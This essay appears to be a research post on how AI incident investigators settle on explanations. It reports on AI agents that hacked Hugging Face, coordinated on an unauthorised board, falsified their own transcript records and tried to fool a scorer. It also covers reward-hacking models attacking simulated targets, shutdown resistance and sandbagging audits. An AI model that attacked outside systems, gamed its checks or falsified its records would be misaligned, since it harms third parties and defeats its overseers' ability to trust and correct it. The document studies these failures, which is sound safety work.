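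To measure that effect, researchers would have to change a model's suspicion and observe how its behaviour changes. They could add the thought "this may be a test of my alignment" to Mythos 5's reasoning and see how far its 60% rate falls. They could also remove such thoughts from Opus 5.5's reasoning, or suppress the corresponding internal activity, and see whether attacks appear. If Opus 5.5 still refused, better training would be the stronger explanation.

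Anthropic could also test the training directly, because it has two copies of Mythos 5 that received different amounts of alignment training after the halfway point. If it ran both through AISI's 100 exercises and recorded how often each suspected a test, the results would show whether the extra training reduced attacks, increased suspicion, or did both. AISI can't run that comparison alone, but it is sharing its transcripts with METR, the nonprofit already investigating Anthropic's own incidents.

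## Post-mortems of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own the same day, after three researchers had studied the evidence at OpenAI's offices. The two teams agree on most of the events but emphasise different causes, as people who study accidents in industry and medicine would expect.

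### How investigators choose where to stop

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pointed out that a chain of causes has no natural end. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because two vials look alike, and they look alike because the hospital changed supplier to save money. An investigator could stop at the nurse, the labels or the budget. Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop at a cause that is familiar enough to seem reasonable and that they know how to fix. This "stop rule" also depends on the purpose of the inquiry, since someone assigning blame will stop in a different place from someone redesigning the ward.

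Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel (2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. They argued that a manual's assumptions about how accidents happen determine what investigators look for, and that "what you look for is what you find".

The physician Richard Cook and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker both object to naming a single root cause for an accident. Cook argues that in a well-defended system, such as a hospital, several things must go wrong together before anyone gets hurt. Dekker argues that investigators construct a cause from the facts they choose to connect. He says they should ask why the people involved thought their decisions made sense at the time.

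Some explanations are still better than others. If clearer labels would have kept the patient from getting the wrong drug, the labels were a cause, and the hospital can check this by changing the labels and counting errors.

### What each team asked

In its report, OpenAI set out to explain what its agents did, why its safeguards failed and how it would prevent a repeat. That report is 37 pages long and the other post-mortem is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

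In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answered seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the exercise itself had contributed. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

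The answer to the seventh question was yes, because many of the tasks were impossible. Investigators who ask whether an exercise contributed are likely to find that it did, but in this case OpenAI's figures support the answer. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, where they later coordinated the attack:

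(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. The agents didn't choose their tasks, so this correlation is better evidence of a cause than most. But the correlation doesn't explain why these models responded to an impossible task by attacking a company instead of giving up.

### What each team published

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from millions of training and test runs. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company published "essentially no verbatim model reasoning". Readers get OpenAI's conclusions, some charts and a detailed timeline, but can't check its interpretation of what the models wrote.

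Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, which paraphrases others. In one quoted passage, an agent notes that the attack is outside the intended scope, then continues: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

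Wijk and colleagues' understanding changed a good deal as they got more data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. They wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI twice invited them back. On the last visit they received a nearly complete set of transcripts, chosen by whether an agent had used the board.

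They learned only then that some agents had falsified their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and every case they saw was a small, obvious test. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts, but neither team explains the difference.

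The investigation's independence was also limited. Wijk and colleagues say that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the LessWrong forum, called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes.

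A more unusual limitation was that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the transcript review. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the plan. Having people reread a random sample of transcripts would show how much this bias affected the findings.

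### Looking for answers or for the scorer

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers to their test. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in August, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to know how the scoring worked.

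The order of events favours the second explanation. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret code called a flag. About two days before the main attack, and within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate flags without solving the tasks. An agent that only wanted the right answer could have stopped there. They kept going because they had read the research paper describing the exercise and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly.

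The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI wasn't running that check. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so their false belief about the scoring was one of the causes of the attack.

Wijk and colleagues also had Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check these labels carefully, and the categories overlap, since another agent's transcript might reveal both a solution and how the scorer treated it. OpenAI's explanation is therefore incomplete but not simply wrong, and its report describes attempts to mislead the scorer elsewhere.

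Prevention depends on the agent's goal. Keeping solutions off the internet would remove the incentive for an agent trying to copy them, but not for one trying to make cheating look legitimate.

The transcripts also offer evidence on whether agents' remarks about authorisation affect what they do. Agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them. One agent did refuse to take part after calling the attack malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner, and dropped the idea when a different agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. These examples suggest that such concerns sometimes affect behaviour, but a few selected cases can't show how often.

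Resampling could give a better estimate, but OpenAI had blocked access to the research model as a precaution and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Sol was still available, so investigators could replay its transcripts with the other agents' messages removed, or with a solvable task in place of the impossible one, and see how much each change reduced the attacks. The messages may have mattered a lot, since over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined in.

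### Where the explanations stop

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Cook and Dekker warn against explanations that name a single root cause. OpenAI had claimed to find one for the goblins, but it does not do so here.

OpenAI also traces the behaviour to training. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate a hidden program, but the agent found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded the copy. Cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. OpenAI believes its models learned to set up unofficial channels partly because it had trained them to cooperate through an official one.

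For each cause it names, OpenAI announces a remedy, as Rasmussen's rule predicts. In each case there is a further question that the report doesn't answer:

| Cause | Remedy | Further question |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment didn't contain the agents | Several independent layers of isolation | Why did tests resume two days after staff found that agents had compromised part of it? |
| Training rewarded cheating | More rewards for aligned behaviour, and thresholds for intervening | Why did nobody act as cheating became more common? |
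| Monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding | Monitoring of training and tests as well | Why had research models received less attention? |
| Leaders didn't grasp the significance of early signs | A protocol for escalating them | Why did the staff who saw those signs let the work continue? |

Dekker would press the last question. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the same hacking exercise, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They look obvious now, but OpenAI doesn't say what the staff thought was happening or how many similar alerts had proved harmless. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

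Wijk and colleagues take the explanation less far, stopping at what the agents wanted. They found that agents wanted to fool the scorer and often to help one another, even at the risk of failing their own tasks. An OpenAI researcher suggested to them that training in cooperation might explain the wish to help, but they couldn't pursue this because training was out of scope.

The word "rare" is the least convincing part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July and restarted the tests the next day. By the end of 8 July, agents had created two new boards, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. This response wasn't unusual for agents in those circumstances. The circumstances weren't very unusual either, since OpenAI acknowledges that it can't ensure every training task is solvable as intended, and it wants its models to be persistent.

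### Is the problem prosaic?

Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic", meaning a set of ordinary faults with ordinary fixes. Some findings by Wijk and colleagues support this criticism, because they show tendencies in the agents that better isolation would not change. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

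One reply is that safeguards are the right causes to name when the aim is to prevent another such attack. Effective isolation would have stopped this one whatever the agents wanted, and OpenAI can improve isolation without first settling what their motives were. A hospital can likewise relabel its vials before it fully understands how nurses make mistakes. Rasmussen's point about the purpose of an inquiry supports this reply.

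OpenAI also has some evidence that its safeguards would help. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced the agents' tendency to compromise systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Both results need some caution. OpenAI revised the monitoring after the incident, so catching that incident is an easy test. Incidents that the designers hadn't seen would be a better one. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers, which could be enough, because a few agents made the discoveries that hundreds of others followed.

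The reply justifies fixing the safeguards first, but it doesn't show that the agents attacked because the safeguards failed. Agents with the same tendencies might find a different weakness. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents even with better security controls.

Mowshowitz's criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did look for causes in training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company found alignment had failed as much as security had. The complaint about missing evidence is stronger, because without the reasoning of the models or of the employees who saw the early signs, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the problem is prosaic.

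### Anthropic's test of one cause

An Anthropic experiment gives some support to the idea that rewarded cheating led to the attack. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) took a partly trained Claude model and trained it further on 80 sets of tasks whose scoring they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and then attacked outside companies in simulated security tests. In one test it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons, but it attacked anyway. The copy saved before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

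Anthropic ran a variant of Opus 4.8 from this research, along with eight production models, through a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident. Each model received a task it couldn't complete honestly, and the only way to get the flag was to attack a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the production models attacked, but the variant did in 38% of runs (error bar about 26% to 52%).

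Anthropic's result is good evidence that training on exploitable rewards can make a model willing to carry out such an attack, but it isn't evidence that this happened at OpenAI. Other causes could have produced the same behaviour. OpenAI's research model was also unusually persistent and had learned to cooperate with other agents. Anthropic didn't test a model that had those traits but had never been rewarded for cheating, so its result can't show which of the three factors mattered most.

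OpenAI's training records show that the research model was rewarded for cheating during training. This makes the explanation more likely, but there might still have been another cause, just as the wiring might have started the house fire even if the faulty heater was on that night.

The simulation also differed from the incident in ways that could matter. The simulated flag was in a private dataset, so the agent could get the answer by attacking, as in OpenAI's account of the motive. In the real incident, most agents were apparently looking for information about the scorer. The simulated agent could read notes left by others, but it didn't have hundreds of active collaborators giving it assignments.

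The production models showed no attacks, but the test may have been too small to detect rare ones. The error bar suggests that Anthropic ran the variant about 50 times. If it also ran each production model 50 times, a model that attacks in one run out of 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of showing no attacks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. At that rate, about ten out of every 10,000 agents would attack, and they could then recruit others.

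Anthropic and its researchers drew cautious conclusions. Qi, Wright and colleagues call reward hacking "a plausible risk factor", and Anthropic says high rates of it "might raise the risk" of such an attack.

Finding the actual cause would require experiments on the training of OpenAI's own model, of the kind METR recommends. OpenAI could retrain a copy of the research model from before cheating became common twice, once with the exploitable tasks repaired and once without the cooperation training. It could then run both versions through the same exercise in a properly sealed environment. This would be expensive, though experiments on a smaller model might provide a useful first answer. If the version trained on repaired tasks still attacked as often as the original, rewarded cheating could not have been the main cause, even though it was enough to produce attacks in Anthropic's model.

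## What the cases share, and which practices catch the error

The table compares nine cases, including the dispute over the goals of OpenAI's agents, in which people had an explanation for surprising AI behaviour before anyone had tested the strongest alternative. Where nobody ran a test that would distinguish the two explanations, the table gives one that could have been run. It omits GPT-4o's flattery because OpenAI named several causes at once and reported no test of any of them.

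| Case | First explanation | Evidence for it | Strongest rival | Separating test | Time to revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | The method shows what training taught the network | Probes beat chance, and descriptions of features scored well | The information was already in the input | Repeat the analysis on random networks | Varied by method |
| Modular addition | The network adds angles (the Clock) | A formula explained 95% of the variation in scores | It uses midpoints (the Pizza) | Check whether scores depend on the distance between inputs | Months, and still disputed |
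| Facebook's bots | Researchers took fright at a secret language | Garbled messages | Nothing rewarded the bots for using English | Read the published paper | Days |
| "Lazy" GPT-4 | It had learned to slow down in December | Responses were 5% shorter with a December date | Any change of date alters the length | Try all twelve months (not run on that model) | Never settled |
| Shutdown resistance | A survival drive | o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs | Unclear instructions, or a priority on finishing tasks | Put the shutdown after the task | Weeks |
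| Goblins | The Nerdy reward was the root cause | The reward favoured goblins in 76.2% of datasets | The habit came from internet text and the reward amplified it | Train copies with and without the reward (not run) | Not revised |
| Anthropic's incidents | Claude thought its targets were simulated | Claude's chain of thought | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Add signs of a real internet and resample | 41 days |
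| AISI's incident | None adopted, though false belief was the obvious candidate | Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" | It attacked whatever it would say about harm | Correct its notes and let it continue | 80 days to a fuller analysis |
| Hugging Face | The agents wanted the answers to their test | They searched datasets for solutions | They wanted to know how the scoring worked | Check whether they could already pass without the answers | About a month |

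How quickly an explanation was revised had little to do with how much money or work the test took. Trying all twelve months on GPT-4 Turbo would have cost about $70, and nobody did it. A test that cheap can go undone for years if checking the explanation isn't anyone's job. Anthropic's replays took far more work, but the company had the model, the transcripts and a published claim it had come to doubt. Another group re-examined shutdown resistance within weeks because it could easily build its own version of the experiment.

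### Habits that recur

People usually settled on one cause, but naming more doesn't solve the problem by itself. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI blames its September cases on security controls that were too weak to catch the behaviour and on models that had improved faster than it expected. Those two factors would fit almost any misbehaviour by a new model. In one of the six cases, a model couldn't find some earnings figures and made them up. Weak controls may explain why nobody stopped it, but not why it invented the figures.

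Models' statements misled investigators most when there was no other evidence to check them against. In July, Anthropic had only Claude's remarks about a simulation. Palisade had experimental evidence against the reason its models gave, and at Hugging Face the order of events supported what the agents wrote about the scorer.

Explanations often relied on a single striking run instead of many. The clearest example is Anthropic, which was encouraged early on by a research model that backed off by itself. Other explanations lacked needed comparisons. Some researchers probed a trained network without a null model, and Lynch compared December only with May.

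The cases also differ in who made the mistake, if anyone did. No rival to the Clock was known, so Nanda and colleagues did not neglect one. AISI had an obvious explanation available but left the question open. Newspaper readers concluded much more than Facebook's researchers had claimed, whereas Anthropic gave the July explanation itself.

Few of the first explanations turned out to be completely wrong. The story about frightened researchers at Facebook was false, and a strong survival drive doesn't fit the shutdown experiments well. But the Nerdy reward probably did make goblins more common, some of the agents at Hugging Face probably were looking for solutions, and Mythos 5's beliefs about what was real did affect its behaviour. The winter break remains a possible explanation for GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour. Later work mostly narrowed the first claim or added another cause. Well-known cases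 like these can't show how often first explanations survive in general.

### Considering the opposite

Explaining why something might happen can make it seem more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as killing himself or giving money to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but they still judged it more likely than people who hadn't explained it did. In related work, the extra confidence lasted a week.

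One account of this effect is that the reasons people have just thought of come to mind most easily when they make the judgment. Another is that to explain an outcome, people must temporarily assume it is true, and they then interpret the rest of the evidence on that assumption. Either would be a problem for a team that spends its first day after an incident drafting an explanation.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a remedy on two tasks, judging new evidence about social issues and testing impressions of someone's personality. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies on both sides. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little. It worked better to have them ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

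A reader of Lynch's experiment could easily have asked what they would have concluded if GPT-4's December responses had been 5% longer. If they would have concluded that GPT-4 had learned to work hard before the holidays, then response length was a weak test of their explanation.

Hirt and Markman wanted to know why the remedy works. People who explain two opposite outcomes might choose an answer between them, become confused and pick the middle of the scale, or realise that the matter is less predictable than they thought and begin to imagine further outcomes. With only two possible outcomes, all three processes can produce the same moderate answer.

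The researchers used events with more than two possible outcomes. Consider a special-education pupil who joins an ordinary class. One group explains why the pupil's work might improve and why it might stay the same, while another explains why it might get worse and why it might stay the same. If people average the two outcomes they explained, the first group should be more optimistic. If they are confused, both groups should choose the middle and report little confidence. If they imagine other outcomes, both groups should confidently give the same forecast, which needn't be in the middle.

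The results of the first two experiments favoured the last account. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, and participants went on to consider outcomes they hadn't been asked to explain. The third experiment showed that the effect depends on how plausible the alternative seems. An investigator who lists an implausible alternative as a formality will probably get little from it.

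Generating alternative explanations also has to feel manageable. Hirt, Kardes and Markman, in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, describe it as useful when people find the alternatives easy to produce, and they found signs that the habit can carry over to unrelated judgments. Asking a team for ten rival explanations may therefore backfire, because someone who struggles to think of a sixth may conclude that the first was right. Asking for two or three good ones would be safer.

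Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, where the stakes are low and the exercise comes immediately before the judgment. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, found that one session of training with an educational game improved decisions outside the laboratory too. A bigger gap is that Hirt and Markman measured forecasts of what would happen, while an incident team knows what happened and wants the cause. Considering alternatives can also make people less sure of a forecast without leading them to the right answer, so a team still has to test the alternatives it considers.

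### Several hypotheses and a written prediction

The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin recommended in 1890 that scientists develop several explanations from the start. He thought that people grow fond of an explanation they have produced, as parents do of a child, and then look for facts that suit it. Someone who develops several explanations is less likely to favour one.

In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt turned this advice into a procedure called strong inference. As Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) summarise it, researchers begin with plausible alternatives and collect data that distinguish between them. Platt wanted each experiment to exclude at least one hypothesis. Researchers would then divide the remaining hypotheses into more specific versions and repeat the process. Hirt and Markman's study of the classroom forecasts follows much the same plan.

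Platt believed that some sciences, such as molecular biology, moved faster than others because their researchers worked this way. His evidence was a selection of successes. Molecular biologists also had new instruments and unusually tractable problems, so the comparison can't show how much the method contributed.

Chamberlin's version suits AI incidents better in one respect, because it allows for several causes acting together. His example was the basins of the Great Lakes, which rivers, glaciers and movements of the earth's crust may all have shaped, so the useful question is how much each contributed. A team that followed Platt too literally might try to decide whether impossible tasks or rewarded cheating caused the Hugging Face attack, when removing either one might have prevented it.

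Writing down a prediction before the test stops people from adjusting the explanation to fit the result. Some of the best evidence for this practice comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other changes over those years, including in the standard treatments that new ones had to beat, are unlikely to explain the whole fall from 57% to 8%.

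Fixing the analysis in advance also matters, because a team that tries several reasonable analyses can report whichever one agrees with its explanation, without anyone intending to mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which research groups given the same brain-imaging data and the same question reached different results.

In July, Anthropic could have written that if a false belief explained the attacks, adding realistic signs of a live internet should at least halve the rate at which Mythos 5 acted outside its test environment. The later experiment would have contradicted that prediction. A good prediction would also have specified how to check whether the signs had changed what the model believed, since Anthropic's two measures of this gave different results. Without an agreed check, each side can choose the measure it prefers.

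In a 2018 essay on bad habits in machine-learning papers, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that authors often present speculation as explanation, and asked them to label it as speculation. One of their examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique for speeding up neural network training. Its inventors said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes during training in the distribution of the numbers that each layer receives. Other papers repeated this as established fact.

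Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the idea that year by adding noise after the normalisation step, which made the distributions less stable than in an ordinary network. The networks still trained well. By then the original explanation had circulated for about three years, although the test was simple.

Labelling an explanation as untested takes almost no effort, but later accounts may omit the label, as they did with the caveats about goblins and shutdown resistance. They are more likely to keep it if it names the missing test, as in "we think the reward caused this, but we haven't trained a model without it", because anyone who repeats the claim then has a specific omission to explain.

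### Auditing games

Investigators of a real incident seldom learn for certain whether they were right, which makes it hard to find out which methods work. Auditing games solve this by having one group plant a flaw in a model and another group look for it. The organisers know the flaw, so they can score the investigators.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game of this type in 2025. They trained a model with the hidden aim of doing whatever the programs that score models in training would reward, even where those programs were wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. The fourth team failed. It could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, but the result supports METR's request for deep access when it investigates incidents.

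*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the exercise to 56 models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and produced four versions of each by varying how the model learned the behaviour and how it learned not to confess. The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

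| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote many varied texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a method of pushing the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Extra evidence sometimes lowered the agent's success rate. With the summaries, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up accurate clues without helping the agent. The agent might hardly use the tool, fail to separate useful clues from noise, or have the right clue and not form a hypothesis from it.

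The ten guesses limit what the game can show about premature closure, because an agent that settles on the wrong explanation early can still list nine others and win. If the agent had to name one explanation and state its confidence, the organisers could measure how often it was confident but wrong, and whether making it list rival explanations first helped. This would directly test the advice from psychology, and it could use the 56 existing models.

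Another weakness of AuditBench is that every model in it has something to find, whereas investigators of real behaviour also need to recognise when nothing is wrong. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless models in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A team of human investigators received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The team classified only one correctly and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. In the next phase, with more powerful methods, it classified two correctly.

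Calling every model harmless would have been right for three of the five. The harmless models had odd habits that made them look harmful, and the investigators knew some models were harmful. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the other team was trying to deceive the investigators. Still, an incident team is in a similar position, since it already knows something went wrong and every strange sentence in a transcript can look like a clue.

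The planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In AuditBench, the best tool helped most with models trained on documents describing their behaviour, and much less with models trained on example conversations. The goblins and the attack on Hugging Face were not planted, so auditing games are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often an investigation will succeed. Compact proofs are a stricter check, but so far they are practical only for small networks.

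### Disclosure deadlines

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI set targets for how quickly it will disclose model misbehaviour, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin report that it will publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if the case needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, will take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. Any employee can flag a case, and employees who disagree with a disclosure decision can take it to senior leaders.

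These targets are voluntary, but OpenAI has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and fifteen days for certain other serious harms. Those reports go to regulators, who don't have to publish them.

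Publishing quickly lets the victims of an attack protect themselves and lets other companies look for the same behaviour in their own models. Anthropic did this well in July, publishing four business days after it found its incidents. But its better diagnosis came almost six weeks later, long after a twelve-day limit would have passed. A deadline that protects victims will often leave too little time for the experiments that identify a cause.

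The deadline should apply to the facts, and the causes can come later. A first notice can say what the model did, when, to whom, and whether it could happen again. It can quote what the model wrote without adding that the model believed it. It can also list the explanations under consideration and the next test for each. Later versions should be dated and leave the earlier text visible, so readers can see what changed and why.

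AISI came close to this with its August report and October experiments. It had an easier task than Anthropic in one way, because it had not made the model and so had less to lose from an unflattering explanation. One good example doesn't show that companies would do the same under pressure.

A reasonable objection is that readers won't wait. If a company publishes a frightening transcript without a cause, newspapers will provide one, as they did for Facebook's bots. A list of plausible rival explanations may help, given what Hirt and Markman found, but it won't make a good headline, and a later correction will reach fewer people than the original story. The company could still say which popular explanations it has already ruled out, which would have been useful in the Facebook case in 2017.

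Facts can't be entirely separated from causes, because someone has to decide whether an event counts as an incident, and that decision can depend on an early diagnosis. The Next Web reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it harmed another company, but regarded the so-called wiki incident as a research finding and didn't disclose it for weeks. Under the new framework, the time limit is of little use until staff choose a track. A case that looks minor on the first day may get too little investigation for anyone to learn that it wasn't. Reopening a random sample of the cases classed as minor would show how often this happens.

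Dated revisions are also of limited use if outsiders can't check them. OpenAI says in its framework that decisions about AI development should rest on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). OpenAI's report on Hugging Face didn't meet that standard because it quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. Anthropic came closer when it released the Mythos 5 transcript.

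### The case for stopping early

Investigators can't study every strange output in depth. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in September. If 20,000 of them each took a researcher two days, the work would occupy about 180 people for a year, during which they would not be improving security or training safer models. Most of the incidents will have to get a rough explanation or none.

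A rough explanation is often enough, as it was when OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o. Rasmussen's stop rule, by which investigators stop at a cause they know how to fix, is sensible when the fix works regardless of the deeper cause.

Asking for more evidence can also be a way to avoid acting. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking caused cancer, long after the evidence justified warning people. An AI company could similarly refuse to restrict a model until someone proves that it "really" intended harm. A critic who demands that investigators rule out every rival explanation sets a standard that no explanation can meet, because there will always be another rival.

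So the useful question is whether a test could change what someone does, and by enough to pay for itself. More testing is worthwhile when:

expected loss without the test − expected loss with it > cost of the test + cost of the delay

Suppose a company's agents have been breaking rules, and the company has two possible explanations. It is 80% sure that the cause is impossible tasks, in which case it should repair the tasks. Otherwise the cause is a faulty reward, and it should retrain the model. Choosing the wrong remedy would cost $5 million. A test would cost $100,000, including the delay, and would identify the right cause 90% of the time.

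Without the test, the company repairs the tasks and has a 20% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of $1 million. If it runs the test, it repairs whichever one the result points to. A result pointing to the reward shifts the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of the tasks to 9 to 4 in favour of the reward, so switching makes sense. The company is then wrong only when the test is wrong, 10% of the time, and its expected loss falls to $500,000, a saving of five times the cost of the test.

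| How sure the company is | Cost of the wrong remedy | Expected loss without the test | Expected loss with it | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5 million | $1 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| 95% | $5 million | $250,000 | $250,000 | No |
| 80% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | No |

In the last row, the stakes are too low to justify the test, as they might be for a harmless verbal habit. In the middle row, the test would be worthless even if it were free, because the company would repair the tasks whatever the result. If it starts out 95% sure that the tasks are the cause and the result points to the reward, it should still be about 68% sure of that.

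The rule has some gaps. It counts only the present decision, but the test is more valuable if the company may use the same explanation again when it trains its next model or advises a regulator. It also leaves out causes that nobody has thought of. And it relies on the company's stated confidence, although a satisfying story can make people feel surer than their evidence allows. A team that says it is 95% sure should redo the calculation at 80%. If the answer changes from "stop" to "test", as it does here, the team should ask what evidence supports its extra confidence, and run the test if it can't say.
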